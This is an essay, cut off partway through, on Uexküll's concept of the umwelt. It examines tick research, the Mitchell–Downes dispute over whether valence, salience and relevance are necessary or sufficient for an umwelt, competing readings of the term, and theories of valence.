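# The umwelt, and whether valence, salience and relevance are enough for a self-centred model of the world

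## Uexküll's umwelt and the question of sufficiency

An organism's umwelt is the world as it exists for that organism. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave the word this technical sense; in ordinary German it means "environment", as Tønnessen notes in *Uexküllian phenomenology* (2015). On Uexküll's view, a dog and a tick in the same meadow live in different umwelten, because each can sense different things there and has different uses for them. The idea influenced the early study of animal behaviour and later psychology, cognitive science and semiotics, the study of signs.

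Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* that an umwelt entails valence, salience and relevance. Roughly, things in it are good or bad for the organism, some of them take priority at a given moment, and they bear on what the organism needs. Stephen Downes, a Canadian philosopher who writes mostly about online learning, replied that the three may be necessary for an umwelt but are not sufficient. Anyone who agrees with Downes needs to explain what else an umwelt requires. If the three are sufficient, anything that has them has an umwelt, however simple it is.

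### Uexküll and his opponents

Uexküll was a German-speaking biologist from Estonia who studied the behaviour and physiology of marine animals. Like most of his colleagues, he at first expected to explain them in mechanical terms, but by the turn of the century he had abandoned mechanism for good. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*, attributes this change partly to Uexküll's own results and partly to the embryologist Hans Driesch, who found that a sea urchin embryo cut in half early enough grows into two complete animals. Both Driesch and Uexküll took this as proof that animals are not machines.

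Uexküll argued against physiologists who analysed an animal as a bundle of reflexes, and against behaviourists, who by his account dismissed sensation and will as mere appearance. He wanted biology to treat each animal as a subject, and he took Immanuel Kant as his model. Kant held that the structure of the human mind shapes what humans can experience. Uexküll extended the claim to the body, with its sense organs and nervous system, and to other animals. *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism Revamped in Biology* dates his concept of the umwelt to his 1909 book on the outer and inner worlds of animals.

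Uexküll also disagreed with Darwin, though commentators dispute how much. According to Feiten, he rejected Darwin's account of how species change and adapt. *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism Revamped in Biology* presents a milder disagreement, in which he objected to a purely mechanical account of evolution but left some room for natural selection. Kirschner (2023), in *The institutional fate of Uexküll’s umwelt theory at the University of Hamburg*, describes how his view of Darwin increasingly isolated him at the Institute for Umwelt Research, founded in 1928, and how he courted the National Socialists when his retirement in 1935 threatened to close it. He also had political reasons for courting them. He held that a state is an organism to which its members are wholly subordinate, and according to Feiten he saw the Nazi rise to power as confirming that theory. Some commentators think his politics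 are inseparable from his biology. Feiten replies that states are not literally organisms, and that without this comparison Uexküll's account of nature has no direct relevance to politics. That seems right for the concepts below, none of which involves a state.

### Surroundings, umwelt and the functional cycle

Von Uexküll (2010), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a translation of his popular book of 1934, asks the reader to stand before a flowering meadow and imagine a bubble around each animal in it. The bubble contains every feature that the animal has access to. Step inside, and many of the meadow's colours and shapes vanish, while things that seemed unconnected now belong together. The bubble is the umwelt. (The translator prints "environment" for it throughout, which can confuse an English reader, since the contrast with the environment in the usual sense is the whole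 point.)

Uexküll distinguishes an animal's umwelt, such as a meadow as the animal experiences it, from its surroundings (*Umgebung*), the same meadow as an outside observer describes it. He adds that these surroundings are just the human umwelt. He is therefore contrasting the animal's world with that of the person watching it, and he offers no third, neutral description by which to judge the two.

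An umwelt has two halves. The perception world (*Merkwelt*) is everything the subject perceives. The effect world (*Wirkwelt*) is everything it brings about by acting. What joins them is the functional cycle, a loop that runs through the animal and the object it is dealing with:

1. A property of the object stimulates a sense organ, and the animal registers it as a cue. Uexküll calls the cue a perception mark.
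2. The cue sets off an impulse in the parts of the nervous system that control movement.
3. The movement leaves some change on the object, which he calls an effect mark.
4. Since the properties of an object hang together, that change alters the property that supplied the cue. In his formula, "The effect mark extinguishes the perception mark."

Silencing an alarm clock is a loop of this kind, because the noise prompts a hand movement that ends the noise. A reflex arc begins at a receptor and ends at a muscle, whereas Uexküll's cycle continues through the object and back to the senses, so what an animal does helps determine what it perceives next.

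### The tick

Uexküll's main example is a female tick, one or two millimetres long, that has mated and must feed on mammal's blood before she can lay her eggs. She has no eyes and cannot hear. A general sensitivity to light in her skin guides her up to the tip of a branch, where she waits. Three functional cycles then follow, each supplying the cue for the next.

| Cue | Action | Change that ends the cycle |
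|---|---|---|
| Butyric acid, an odour from the mammal's skin glands | She lets go and falls | She strikes hair, and the touch displaces the smell |
| The touch of hair | She runs about | She reaches a bare patch, and its warmth displaces the touch |
| The warmth of bare skin | She bores in and pumps blood | Uexküll names no further cue; after the meal she drops off, lays her eggs and dies |

Uexküll tells the tick's story twice, with the same cues in a slightly different order. In the other version, the tick senses warmth before she searches for bare skin. The warmth shows that she has landed on an animal, and touch then leads her to a spot with little hair. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up and waits again.

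A physiologist would call the tick's behaviour three reflexes. Uexküll agrees, but complains that this description leaves out the interesting fact that hundreds of effects reach the tick from a mammal's body and only these three count for her. "Why these three and no others?" he asks, and he answers in terms of her needs, because she requires the mammal in order to reproduce. He compares her to a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake. We can see that raisins have a special biological significance for the gourmet, and butyric acid for the tick, without knowing how either tastes to the one who picks it out. Something close to relevance was therefore in the concept from the beginning. But Uexküll also insists that the tick is a subject at the centre of her own world, and the tension between these two ways of talking is one source of the later disputes over what "umwelt" means.

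The poverty of the tick's world is useful because an animal that responds to only three things, in a fixed order, has few ways to go wrong. Uexküll thinks certainty of action is worth more for a tick than a rich world.

### What later research changes

Ninety years of research on ticks supports parts of Uexküll's account. In *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*, Long, Maskell and colleagues (2023) list butyric acid among the attractants of female *Ixodes* ticks. But ticks that lie in ambush on vegetation also respond to carbon dioxide, body heat, infrared radiation, vibration and many other odours. Long and colleagues swabbed the skin glands of a sedated white-tailed deer and grew the microbes they found there. Of 31 isolates, ten made ticks settle near them in still air and ten others repelled ticks. Carbon dioxide combined with a synthetic copy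 of one microbe's odour attracted more ticks than carbon dioxide alone.

Carbon dioxide affects ticks in a way that Uexküll's scheme has no place for. In *The black-legged tick Ixodes scapularis detects CO2 without the Haller's organ*, Städele (2024) exposed adult ticks to concentrations between 1 and 8 per cent. Walking ticks sped up. Stationary ticks began to wave their forelegs and to quest, the posture in which a tick waits to catch hold of a host, but they started to walk in only a few cases. Städele concludes that the gas rouses ticks and does not draw them towards its source. This seems to conflict with Long's paper, which describes attraction, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the species differ and Long and colleagues' airflow tests of deer microbes used ticks that had already responded to a puff of human breath.

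A tick's forelegs carry the Haller's organ, its main organ of smell, and Städele explains in The Transmitter's *The secret sensory world of ticks* that waving them stirs the air and brings more odour to the organ. This is a functional cycle as Uexküll defined it, in which a cue triggers an action that changes what the animal senses next, though he did not know about this one. He was also wrong about taste. He had read about experiments in which ticks drank any liquid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane, and he inferred that they have no sense of taste. Städele lists taste as one of four senses for which ticks certainly have receptors, along with smell, touch and the sense of heat. She also warns that there are many myths about ticks, and that they have been credited at some point with almost every imaginable sense.

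In Uexküll's account, the tick drops onto small mammals that run underneath, or lets large ones brush her off the branch. The second version is close to the present account, in which ticks, which cannot jump, cling to a host as it passes. Static electricity may also pull them across small gaps. England, Lihou and Robert (2023), in *Static electricity passively attracts ticks onto hosts*, placed live nymphs (the stage before adulthood) of the European tick *Ixodes ricinus* on an earthed metal plate beneath a small steel sphere. With the sphere at 750 volts, a cautious figure for the static charge on a vertebrate, 15 of 20 ticks crossed the air gap and hit the sphere, typically in under a second. With the voltage off, none of 20 did. Positive and negative voltages worked about equally well, which suggests that the field separates charges inside the tick's body and does not rely on a charge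 that the tick already carries. In the team's computer models, a charged cow near a plant produces fields strong enough for this within half a millimetre of the plant. The team did not observe the crossing on wild hosts, so it is not known how often it happens outdoors.

Something can matter to an animal's survival without being part of its umwelt, and static charge may be an example. The electric field acts on the tick and may determine whether she gets a meal, but there is no evidence so far that she senses it. England and colleagues think it possible that some of her bristles detect the field, and call for this to be tested. If she does not sense it, the field belongs to her surroundings but not to her umwelt.

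Uexküll's most quoted detail, and his shakiest, is his report that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept ticks alive that had gone hungry for eighteen years. A tick must be able to wait because a mammal seldom passes under the right branch. He thinks no animal could endure an unchanging world for so long, so the waiting tick must be in something like sleep, and her time stops until butyric acid restarts it. From this he draws a general thesis: "Without a living subject, there can be no time."

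Uexküll gives the eighteen-year figure in a single sentence that specifies neither the species nor how the institute kept the animals, and no replication seems to be on record. Long fasts are normal for ticks. Hard ticks, the family to which *Ixodes* belongs, feed only three times in their lives, and *Proteomic changes in various organs of Haemaphysalis longicornis under long-term starvation* puts the length of a generation at up to "some years". In *Borrelia burgdorferi loses essential genetic elements and cell proliferative potential*, a study of the Lyme disease bacterium, researchers kept nymphs unfed at room temperature for 14 months. Eighteen years is about fifteen times that. This does not refute Uexküll, since 14 months is when the researchers took their sample and not when the ticks died, but his number is best treated as an anecdote. A starving tick also uses up its energy reserves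 and has trouble keeping its water balance, so if time stands still for the tick, it does so only in some sense that excludes metabolism. The definitions of umwelt and functional cycle do not depend on any of this.

The corrections mostly affect Uexküll's list of the tick's cues. "Three features and three effect marks" is too short a list, and her response to the same gas depends on whether she is already walking. His broader claim, that she responds to a small selection of what surrounds her and that the selection fits her needs, has held up well.

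### Mitchell's claim and Downes's reply

Mitchell's essay in The Transmitter addresses the different problem of when patterns of neural activity amount to mental representations, the things an animal can think about. He argues that some circuits represent nothing. The stretch reflex, for example, responds to the lengthening of a muscle and doesn't need to pass the information on, whereas the visual system passes information through many stages of processing. An animal that faces too many shifting threats and opportunities for fixed responses to handle needs to bring information together in one place and at the right level of description, in terms of objects rather than the photons that bounced off them.

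To work out which objects an organism can think about, Mitchell turns to its umwelt, or "experienced world". The umwelt starts with the senses, since an animal cannot think about what it cannot detect. A nematode, for example, cannot think about things far away. Mitchell adds that the umwelt also "crucially entails valence, salience and relevance", and describes it as a "self-centered map" of the things that the organism can detect and "cares about". Self-centred here means organised around the organism's own position, body or needs, not selfish.

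Downes replied in a one-paragraph post, most of which concerns his doubt that neuroscience needs the idea that neural activity is *about* anything. At the end he quotes Mitchell's sentence and allows that it may be true, but adds that valence, salience and relevance may be necessary for an umwelt without being, as he would argue, "sufficient to entail it". He does not give the argument, offer a counterexample or suggest what else an umwelt requires.

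A necessary condition for something is one that it cannot lack, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Living on blood is necessary for being a tick, because every tick does it, but it is not sufficient, because bed bugs live on blood too. Being a tick is sufficient for living on blood. Whenever A is sufficient for B, B is necessary for A, and this is all that "A entails B" means.

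Write U for "has an umwelt" and F for "has valence, salience and relevance". What Mitchell asserts with the word "entails" is

U → F

which makes the three features necessary. What Downes denies is

F → U

which would make them sufficient. The second formula is the converse of the first, and neither follows from the other. In Mitchell's sentence the umwelt does the entailing; in Downes's the features would have to do it. Taken at their word, the two men do not disagree at all. Mitchell could accept every word of the reply, and Downes comes close to accepting the claim he is replying to.

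The second half of Mitchell's sentence, though, gives a reason to read him more strongly. "It is a self-centered map" has the form of a definition, and if an umwelt just is a self-centred map of what an organism can detect and cares about, then anything with such a map has an umwelt. Downes may have read it that way. But people often say what a thing is without meaning to define it fully, and Mitchell's argument doesn't need the stronger claim. He uses the umwelt to set limits on what an animal could be thinking about, and necessary conditions are enough for that.

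Even on the strong reading, Downes's objection does not directly contradict the gloss, because the gloss requires more than the three features. It also requires a map with the organism at its centre. Someone could hold that such a map is sufficient for an umwelt and agree with Downes that valence, salience and relevance are not. The two claims conflict only if anything with the three features must also have a self-centred map, and neither man says whether it must.

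One clear case of a system that has valence, salience and relevance but no umwelt would show that Downes is right. Refuting him is harder because it requires showing that no such case is possible, and that depends on how strictly "umwelt" is defined.

The tick poses the opposite problem. Uexküll gave her an umwelt, though he thought it impoverished. He also granted that she runs through three reflexes, each leading to the next, and that sequence doesn't require a map. Mitchell himself classes a simple reflex as a response without representation. So if his gloss is a strict definition, the most famous umwelt in the literature may not qualify as one. A defender of the gloss could reply that "map" is meant loosely, or that real ticks do more than Uexküll knew. Städele's results give the second reply a little support, since a cue whose effect depends on what the animal is already doing is more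 than a fixed reflex, though still far less than a map.

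## Three readings of the word umwelt

Uexküll's readers have never agreed on how strictly to define "umwelt", and use the word in at least three senses. On the detection reading, an umwelt is the part of the surroundings that an organism can sense and act on. On the functional reading, it is the set of things that matter to a system and that the system must tell apart, whether or not the system experiences anything. On the experiential reading, it is the world an individual subject experiences. The strength of Mitchell's claim and of Downes's reply depends on which reading is used.

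Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, divides these uses into two types. A "type 1 umwelt" is the set of physical properties that an organism's body allows it to perceive and act on, and an outside observer could describe it completely. A "type 2 umwelt" is the world of subjective experience that an organism constructs for itself. Feiten thinks that Uexküll mainly meant type 2 and that most later writers have used type 1.

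Type 2 is the experiential reading. Type 1 is roughly the detection reading, but Feiten also counts as "deflated" an account in which the things in an umwelt must matter to the organism that has it. An organism can detect things that don't matter to it, as when a person hears a neighbour's radio without caring about it. Mitchell's three features all concern what matters to an organism, so it is worth splitting Feiten's type 1 in two.

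### The detection reading

Comparative psychologists, who test the abilities of different species, use the detection reading to design experiments. Bueno-Guerra (2018), in *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt in the Evolutionary Study of Cognition*, advises them to work out first what a species can sense and do. Birds see ultraviolet light, so two objects that look identical to the experimenter may look different to a bird, and a bird that picks the right one may have seen that difference rather than solved the problem. Tortoises cannot point, but they can choose between two pictures by touching a screen with their noses. Honeybees can choose between two tasks by flying into one of two chambers. Researchers can design such experiments without knowing what an animal's experience is like, or whether it has any.

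In his 1997 book *Being There*, the philosopher Andy Clark similarly defined an umwelt as "the set of environmental features to which a given type of animal is sensitized". Like Bueno-Guerra, he was talking about kinds of animal, not individuals.

The mathematicians Ay and Löhr (2018), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, make the idea exact. They first model Uexküll's functional cycle as a loop through the world and an agent's sensors, internal state and actuators (such as muscles or motors). At each step, the state of the world determines the probability of each sensor reading. The reading affects the agent's internal state, which affects its action, and the action helps determine the next state of the world.

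Suppose an outside observer can tell two states of the world apart, w and w′. Let a be a sequence of actions, and let P(w, a) stand for the probabilities of all the sensor readings the agent would get over time if the world started in w and the agent carried out a. The agent cannot tell w from w′ exactly when

P(w, a) = P(w′, a) for every sequence of actions a

Ay and Löhr merge all the states that an agent cannot tell apart into one class. A distinction, in their sense, is a set of states made by joining whole classes together. It amounts to a yes-or-no question about the world that the agent could answer just by knowing which class the world is in. The agent's umwelt is the set of all its distinctions. With n classes there are 2ⁿ distinctions, because each class can be either in the set or out of it. (When there are infinitely many distinctions, the mathematics requires what is known as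 a σ-algebra, but the idea is the same.)

For example, a world with only three features (butyric acid, warmth and sunshine), each either present or absent, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. An observer who can tell all eight apart has eight classes, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 distinctions. A tick that senses butyric acid and warmth but not sunshine groups the eight states into four classes. (This tick is a simplification, since Uexküll's own tick has light-sensitive skin.)

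| Butyric acid | Warmth | States she cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Sunny and not sunny |
| Present | Absent | Sunny and not sunny |
| Absent | Present | Sunny and not sunny |
| Absent | Absent | Sunny and not sunny |

Four classes give 2⁴ = 16 distinctions. "There is acid or warmth" is one of them, because it combines the first three classes in the table. "The sun is shining" is not, because it is true in only one of the two states in each class. The observer can therefore answer 240 questions about this world that the tick cannot.

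The example only works if sunshine never affects anything the tick can sense. The definition compares sensor readings over the whole future. If sunshine warmed the branch a few minutes later, a sunny state and a dull one could lead to different readings and would then belong to different classes, even though the tick has no sense of light.

Ay and Löhr also considered a finer division of the world, which separates two states if the world develops differently from them, even if the agent could never find out. In one of their examples, an agent that can only watch gets the equivalent of a fair coin toss at every step from either of two starting states. From one the world stays as it is, while from the other it first passes at random through a state that always gives heads or a state that always gives tails. The finer division separates the two starting states, although the agent can't tell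 them apart. Ay and Löhr choose the coarser division as the agent's umwelt because it depends only on what the agent could learn through its own sensors and actions. That seems right for a concept meant to capture the world as it exists for the organism.

The definition still includes every distinction that follows logically from the sensor readings, even if no part of the animal registers it. A tick with one sensor for acid and another for warmth might have nothing inside her that registers the two together, yet "there is both acid and warmth" is among her sixteen distinctions. Ay and Löhr point this out, and state that they do not assume any conscious experience.

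### Why detection does not require value

Ay and Löhr define the umwelt using only states of the world, possible actions, and the probabilities of sensor readings, so their definition doesn't rank or value anything. Two ticks with identical senses and muscles would have the same four classes and the same sixteen distinctions even if one dropped towards butyric acid and the other fled from it. This is because the definition covers every sequence of actions a tick's body could carry out, whatever she would choose to do. Their umwelten would therefore be identical even if the acid differed in value and urgency for each tick.

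These ticks have valence, salience and relevance, though the definition does not require them. Other systems have an umwelt on this definition but lack all three. Ay and Löhr argue that an agent that can observe but never act should count as having an umwelt, as long as the world it observes is rich enough. (An agent that acts but senses nothing has none, because only other observers can tell its effects apart.) A weather station is an agent of the first kind. It distinguishes warm from cold and wet from dry, but no weather is good or bad for it, and it has no needs that the weather could affect.

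Uexküll's umwelt includes an effect world as well as a perception world, so he would object that the weather station only senses. If a motor turned the station in random directions, its actions would change what it senses next, but still nothing would matter to it. Real animals have the senses they have because those senses served their ancestors' needs, which helps to explain why ticks can smell butyric acid. This explains how ticks came to have their umwelt, but the weather station shows that a system can make distinctions without having needs of its own.

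So on the detection reading, valence, salience and relevance are not even necessary for an umwelt. Mitchell's claim that an umwelt entails them would be false, and Downes would be wrong to allow that they may be necessary.

### The functional reading

Bueno-Guerra describes an unpublished experiment that shows why someone might want the umwelt to include more than what an animal can detect. In a study of morality in apes, she and her colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two human experimenters. The "bad" one had entered a room and hit a third person, while the "good" one had interrupted the fight and consoled the victim. The chimpanzees as a whole showed no consistent preference, but young males consistently chose the bad experimenter. Bueno-Guerra suggests that adolescent males may be looking for strong allies in future fights. If this conjecture is right, the young males could tell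 the two people apart but valued the difference between them in a way that a list of what chimpanzees can sense would not have predicted.

Bueno-Guerra's solution is to add a social sphere to Uexküll's worlds of perception and action. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in a 2015 essay that Feiten quotes at length. He defined every organism's umwelt as the set of things that matter to it and that it therefore needs to discriminate and anticipate as best it can. He also calls this set the organism's ontology, meaning the kinds of things that exist as far as the organism is concerned.

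Dennett says that this has nothing to do with consciousness yet. It is an "engineering" concept, and he compares it to the ontology of a bank of elevators in a skyscraper. That ontology is all the situations the elevators need to distinguish and deal with, which might include a call from the twelfth floor, an overloaded car or a blocked door. He suggests that the umwelt of a starfish, a worm or a daisy is more like the elevators' ontology than like the world as people ordinarily see it.

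Feiten objects that organisms, unlike machines, are living subjects, and that Uexküll developed the concept of the umwelt to attack the view that animals are machines. He thinks Dennett is entitled to disagree with Uexküll but should not imply that they agree. This is hard to dispute as a point about Uexküll, but it does not refute Dennett's concept. A concept can be useful even if the person who coined the word would have hated it, and biologists who reject Uexküll's view of life may still want a term for the things an animal has to deal with.

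A more serious difficulty for the functional reading is that it is unclear what "matters" means for an elevator. If an elevator fails to notice a blocked door, the passenger gets hurt, but nothing bad happens to the elevator, except perhaps that someone replaces it. The passengers and the owner are the ones who need it to notice the door. Dennett's definition mentions only organisms, and he uses elevators as a comparison, so he can avoid saying that anything matters to them. But anyone who applies the functional reading to machines has to decide whether a need that comes from a designer is enough, or whether the system must have its own stakes, meaning that its continued existence depends on what it does.

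Clark has applied the word to machines more directly. In 1997 he compared the tick with Herbert, a robot that collected empty drinks cans, and found the similarity between their "operational worlds" striking. In 2019 he wrote that a simple robot could properly be assigned an umwelt even though it "need not thereby experience any world at all". He describes this robot as sensitive to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that things make possible for an animal, as a branch lets a bird perch. Such sensitivity is more than bare detection, but Clark does not say that anything matters to the robot.

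Someone who holds that an umwelt is a world of experience will deny that Clark's robot has one, so the robot can't be a counterexample to the experiential reading. On the other two readings, a system could have an umwelt without experience, since neither definition mentions experience. The robot is mainly useful for finding out what someone means by "umwelt".

### The experiential reading

Feiten's case for the experiential reading rests partly on what Uexküll meant. Uexküll was not consistent. He sometimes calls an umwelt a "tiny excerpt" or a piece cut out of the surroundings, which is the language of detection. Feiten also shows him describing the same organ in both ways. Uexküll compares the three semicircular canals of the inner ear to a three-dimensional coordinate system. In his popular 1934 book, he connects them with how people move through space, which an observer could study from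 outside. In a 1913 book, he presents them as an update to Kant, who, as Uexküll reads him, had made the three dimensions of space a structural element of the soul. There the canals help explain how anyone can experience a world in space at all.

Feiten thinks the second way of writing is more central to Uexküll's project. One particularly strong piece of evidence is that Uexküll ends both his 1934 book and its 1940 sequel by insisting that human scientists are confined to their own umwelten. He says that better instruments do not give us new sense organs, so even atoms and electrons remain perception marks and ideas of ours. This would be a very odd claim if an umwelt were merely a selection from an objective world that physics describes.

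Feiten also gives two arguments that the detection reading leaves experience out. They correspond to two questions that, according to *Worlds Apart?* (Feiten, Holland and Chemero, 2020), underlie many misreadings of Uexküll: whether an organism selects its umwelt from the material world or constructs it, and whether umwelten belong to individuals or to species.

One argument for treating the umwelt as constructed rather than selected is that the world as physicists describe it contains no experience, so picking out part of it cannot produce any. Uexküll thought that an organism's nervous system turns physical stimuli into signs, which the organism unknowingly projects outwards and experiences as the qualities of objects in space. The construction has already happened by the time the organism perceives anything, and the result looks to it like objective reality.

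Feiten's argument works against anyone who thinks that selection alone explains experience, but adding construction may not be enough to explain it either. A robot that calculates distances from two cameras constructs a description of a three-dimensional scene that neither camera provides alone, and we would need a further argument to show that the robot experiences the scene.

His other argument is that, as far as anyone knows, only individual organisms have experiences, and a species does not. When a biologist describes "the umwelt of the tick", she is describing a typical tick, which is not an actual animal and so experiences nothing. This seems correct, and it means that describing a species' umwelt cannot mean describing an experienced world. It does not follow that an individual's umwelt must be experiential. A colour-blind man and his sister can detect different things, and an observer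 could record the difference without describing what either of them experiences.

### Can a subset of a meaningless world be meaningful?

In *Radical embodiment in two directions*, first published online in 2018, Baggs and Chemero (2021) define the umwelt at the level of the individual but try to avoid treating it as something the individual constructs. They work in ecological psychology, Gibson's school, which holds that animals perceive a real, shared environment directly. They want to reconcile it with enactivism, the view that each organism brings forth its own meaningful world. To do so, they distinguish between the physical world, the habitat of a species (the resources available to a typical member), and the umwelt of an individual. James (2020), in *Bringing Forth Within*, quotes their definition of the umwelt as an individual's "meaningful, lived surroundings". According to the summary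 in *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems*, an individual's abilities and experiences determine which features of the world are especially salient to it.

Baggs and Chemero describe the umwelt as a "subset of the physical world, considered from the vantage point of an animal", rather than as a separate mental realm. But they also say that the physical world is inherently meaningless, while the environment has meaning because it contains affordances. Feiten thinks these claims cannot all be true, because if a set contains no meaning, neither do its subsets. He compares taking a subset to magnifying a picture, which enlarges what is already there but adds nothing.

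The objection is sound if meaning is a property that things have by themselves, as a ball is red. If there are no red balls in a bag, no handful from the bag contains a red ball. But some properties depend on a thing's relation to something else. Before a lottery draw, no ball in the drum is a winning ball. Afterwards six of them are, though the balls themselves have not changed. Affordances seem to be like this. A rock in a river is a stepping stone for an animal with long enough legs, but not for a mouse. Feiten and colleagues themselves quote Gibson's remark that an affordance points both to the environment and to the observer.

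So the physical world is meaningless only when someone describes it without mentioning any animal. The phrase "considered from the vantage point of an animal" brings the animal back in, and parts of the physical world can then have meaning for it without contradiction. *Convergently Emergent* suggests a further reason to include the animal. An animal perceives with several senses at once, and some of the information available to it lies in how light, sound and the other patterns reaching its body relate to one another. That combined pattern exists only when an animal is there to receive it, so nobody could find it by searching a world without animals for the right subset.

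Feiten's argument therefore fails as an objection about meaning, but it is stronger as an objection about experience. An observer could specify every relation between a bee and a flower, including which wavelengths affect her eyes and whether she lands, and still not know what colour she sees, or whether she sees colours in the sense that people do. Baggs and Chemero accept that organisms have experience, but calling the umwelt a subset of the physical world does not explain how. Chemero now seems to hold a similar view, since he co-wrote *Worlds Apart?*, which says that treating the umwelt as a set of relevant elements shared by a species leaves out the subjective experience that was central for Uexküll.

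Feiten reports that the ecological psychologists Martin Fultot and Michael Turvey also take Uexküll's umwelt to be a private, constructed world, and reject the concept for that reason. They prefer Gibson's view that animals share one environment that they can all explore.

Rattasepp (2023), in *The ontological primacy of umwelt*, departs from all three readings. He proposes that the umwelt comes first, and that organism and environment separate out from within it. He notes that umwelten would then not be subjective. He presents this as speculation and does not argue for it in the usual way. The proposal would also make the question about sufficiency very hard to state, since to state it we start with an organism and its features and ask whether these are enough to give it an umwelt.

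### What the sufficiency question becomes

On the detection reading, the three features are trivially sufficient for an umwelt. If something in the surroundings is salient to a system, it has priority in the system's attention or in the control of its actions. The system must therefore be able to distinguish its presence from its absence, which is already a distinction in Ay and Löhr's sense. Relevance without salience would not be enough, as the example of static charge and the tick suggests. On this reading the features are sufficient but not necessary, the reverse of what Downes claims.

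On the functional reading, an umwelt is the set of things that matter to a system and that it must tell apart. This definition nearly settles the question, because it is hard to see how something could be good or bad for a system, and bear on its needs, without mattering to it. Downes could still argue that the elevators have valence, salience and relevance only in a borrowed sense, because the needs belong to someone else. The dispute would then be about whether a system's needs must be its own.

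The question is much harder on the experiential reading, where it becomes whether a system could have valence, salience and relevance and yet experience nothing. The answer depends partly on what valence is. Functional valence is the role that a positive or negative value plays in guiding behaviour, and Clark's robot might have that without any experience. Felt valence is pleasantness or unpleasantness, so anything that has it already experiences something, although a single pang of pain does not obviously amount to a world. Downes's denial is most plausible on the experiential reading, which Mitchell also seems to have had in mind, since he calls the umwelt an "experienced world".

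## What valence is and whether an umwelt needs it

Valence is the positive or negative value that a thing or state has for a system. In people it usually has both a functional and a felt side. When someone touches a hot stove, she pulls her hand away and is more careful around stoves afterwards (functional valence), and the burn hurts (felt valence). Mitchell's sentence about the umwelt does not separate the two, but an umwelt might need only one.

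### Reward, preference and benefit

Valence is easy to confuse with reward, preference and benefit because they coincide in everyday cases. Sugar benefits a hungry bee, she prefers it to water, and finding it makes her more likely to return to the same flower.

A reward is something an animal receives that strengthens the behaviour that led to it. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) describes models of learning in which an agent pursues a few things for their own sake, such as food and safety, and each has a number for its importance. The agent learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action over time, and that expectation is the action's value. So a colour that a bee connects with sugar can have positive valence for her before she gets the sugar.

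A preference compares options, and someone can prefer having a tooth filled to having it pulled even though both have negative valence for her. A preference can also be just a ranking, whereas valence normally has a strength as well as a sign.

Benefit is what does the organism good. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (Mather, 2022) cites a study in which octopuses chose crabs over clams by four to one, although the crabs took more energy to prepare and eat and yielded less. Mather doesn't know why octopuses value crabs so highly. Crabs may supply nutrients that energy yield doesn't measure, and octopuses in the laboratory gain more weight when they can eat crab, so this may not be a case of valence without benefit. Saccharin is a clearer case. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats drank more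 of a liquid the more saccharin it contained, though saccharin gives them no energy.

### Evaluation, command and currency

Philosophers disagree about what kind of state valence is. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) compares the main accounts to see whether they can explain why consciousness evolved.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes valence to be a representation of how good or bad something is. A creature can have this representation without having a concept of goodness, and it comes in degrees, as perceived loudness does. It carries information about how things in the body or the surroundings affect the creature's chances of surviving and reproducing. Other systems use this information to make decisions and to learn.

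In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) treats valence as a command contained in an experience, roughly "get more of this!" or "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. On his account, the pleasantness of a sweet taste is a command to keep tasting, not information that sugar is good for the animal.

Walter Veit, another philosopher, thinks valence evolved as a common currency. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, give the example of an animal that is thirsty, hungry and threatened by a predator at once. It has to choose between drinking, eating and fleeing, which have little in common, and it can compare them if each has a value on the same scale. Veit thinks pleasure and pain supply the scale, and that values on it reflect how each action would affect the animal's fitness.

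The currency account is compatible with the other two, because it concerns what valence is for, while Carruthers and Birch disagree about what sort of state serves that purpose. Their dispute is over how valence leads to action. A command moves the animal directly, whereas an evaluation needs another system to act on it. Carruthers argues that commands would have to carry information about value, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why decision-making came to rely on them. Once that information is there, he argues, the command adds nothing. Mikhalevich is unpersuaded by this appeal to simplicity, because the mind may not be simple.

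The most important question about valence for the umwelt is whether it has to be felt. It need not be if it is an evaluation, but it always is if it is a quality that some experiences have, as on what Mikhalevich calls the hedonic account. Carruthers thinks Birch's view also implies that valence is always felt. Evidence from people doesn't settle the question, because when a bad mood affects the judgements of someone who doesn't realise she is in it, the mood may be unfelt, or she may feel it without noticing.

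Even if all valence were felt, the feeling might have no function. Mikhalevich asks us to imagine that every bird's feathers were blue because of some quirk of development. Every wing would then be blue, but birds would fly just as well if their feathers were another colour. Unpleasantness might likewise accompany avoidance without contributing to it. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Fitch and colleagues, who expect feelings to have functions. If the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened, an animal without it would not learn. That conditional is true, but somebody still has to show that such learning requires the feeling.

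Critics of the currency account point out that people often act from habit or rules of thumb, without working out what each option is worth. Sripada replies that a common scale can operate during learning even if it plays no part in the decision. Someone who has practised rock, paper, scissors for long enough may simply tend to make each move a third of the time. These tendencies are not values, but wins and losses measured on one scale shaped them. He also defines value by its effects on choice and sets aside its complicated connection with pleasure. The physiologist Michel Cabanac's older version of the idea gives felt pleasure the central role. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* replies that Cabanac's proposal could explain how animals choose without showing that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

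### Bacteria and roundworms

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends reliably, but it still finds its way towards food. Biologists understand the mechanism, chemotaxis, in unusual detail:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules from the water, such as the amino acid aspartate, which attracts the bacterium.
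2. While the receptors are empty, they keep an enzyme active that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. This form of CheY makes the motors of the flagella reverse. The cell then tumbles and sets off again in a random direction.
3. Aspartate on the receptors quietens the enzyme. Less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell tumbles less often and swims straight for longer.
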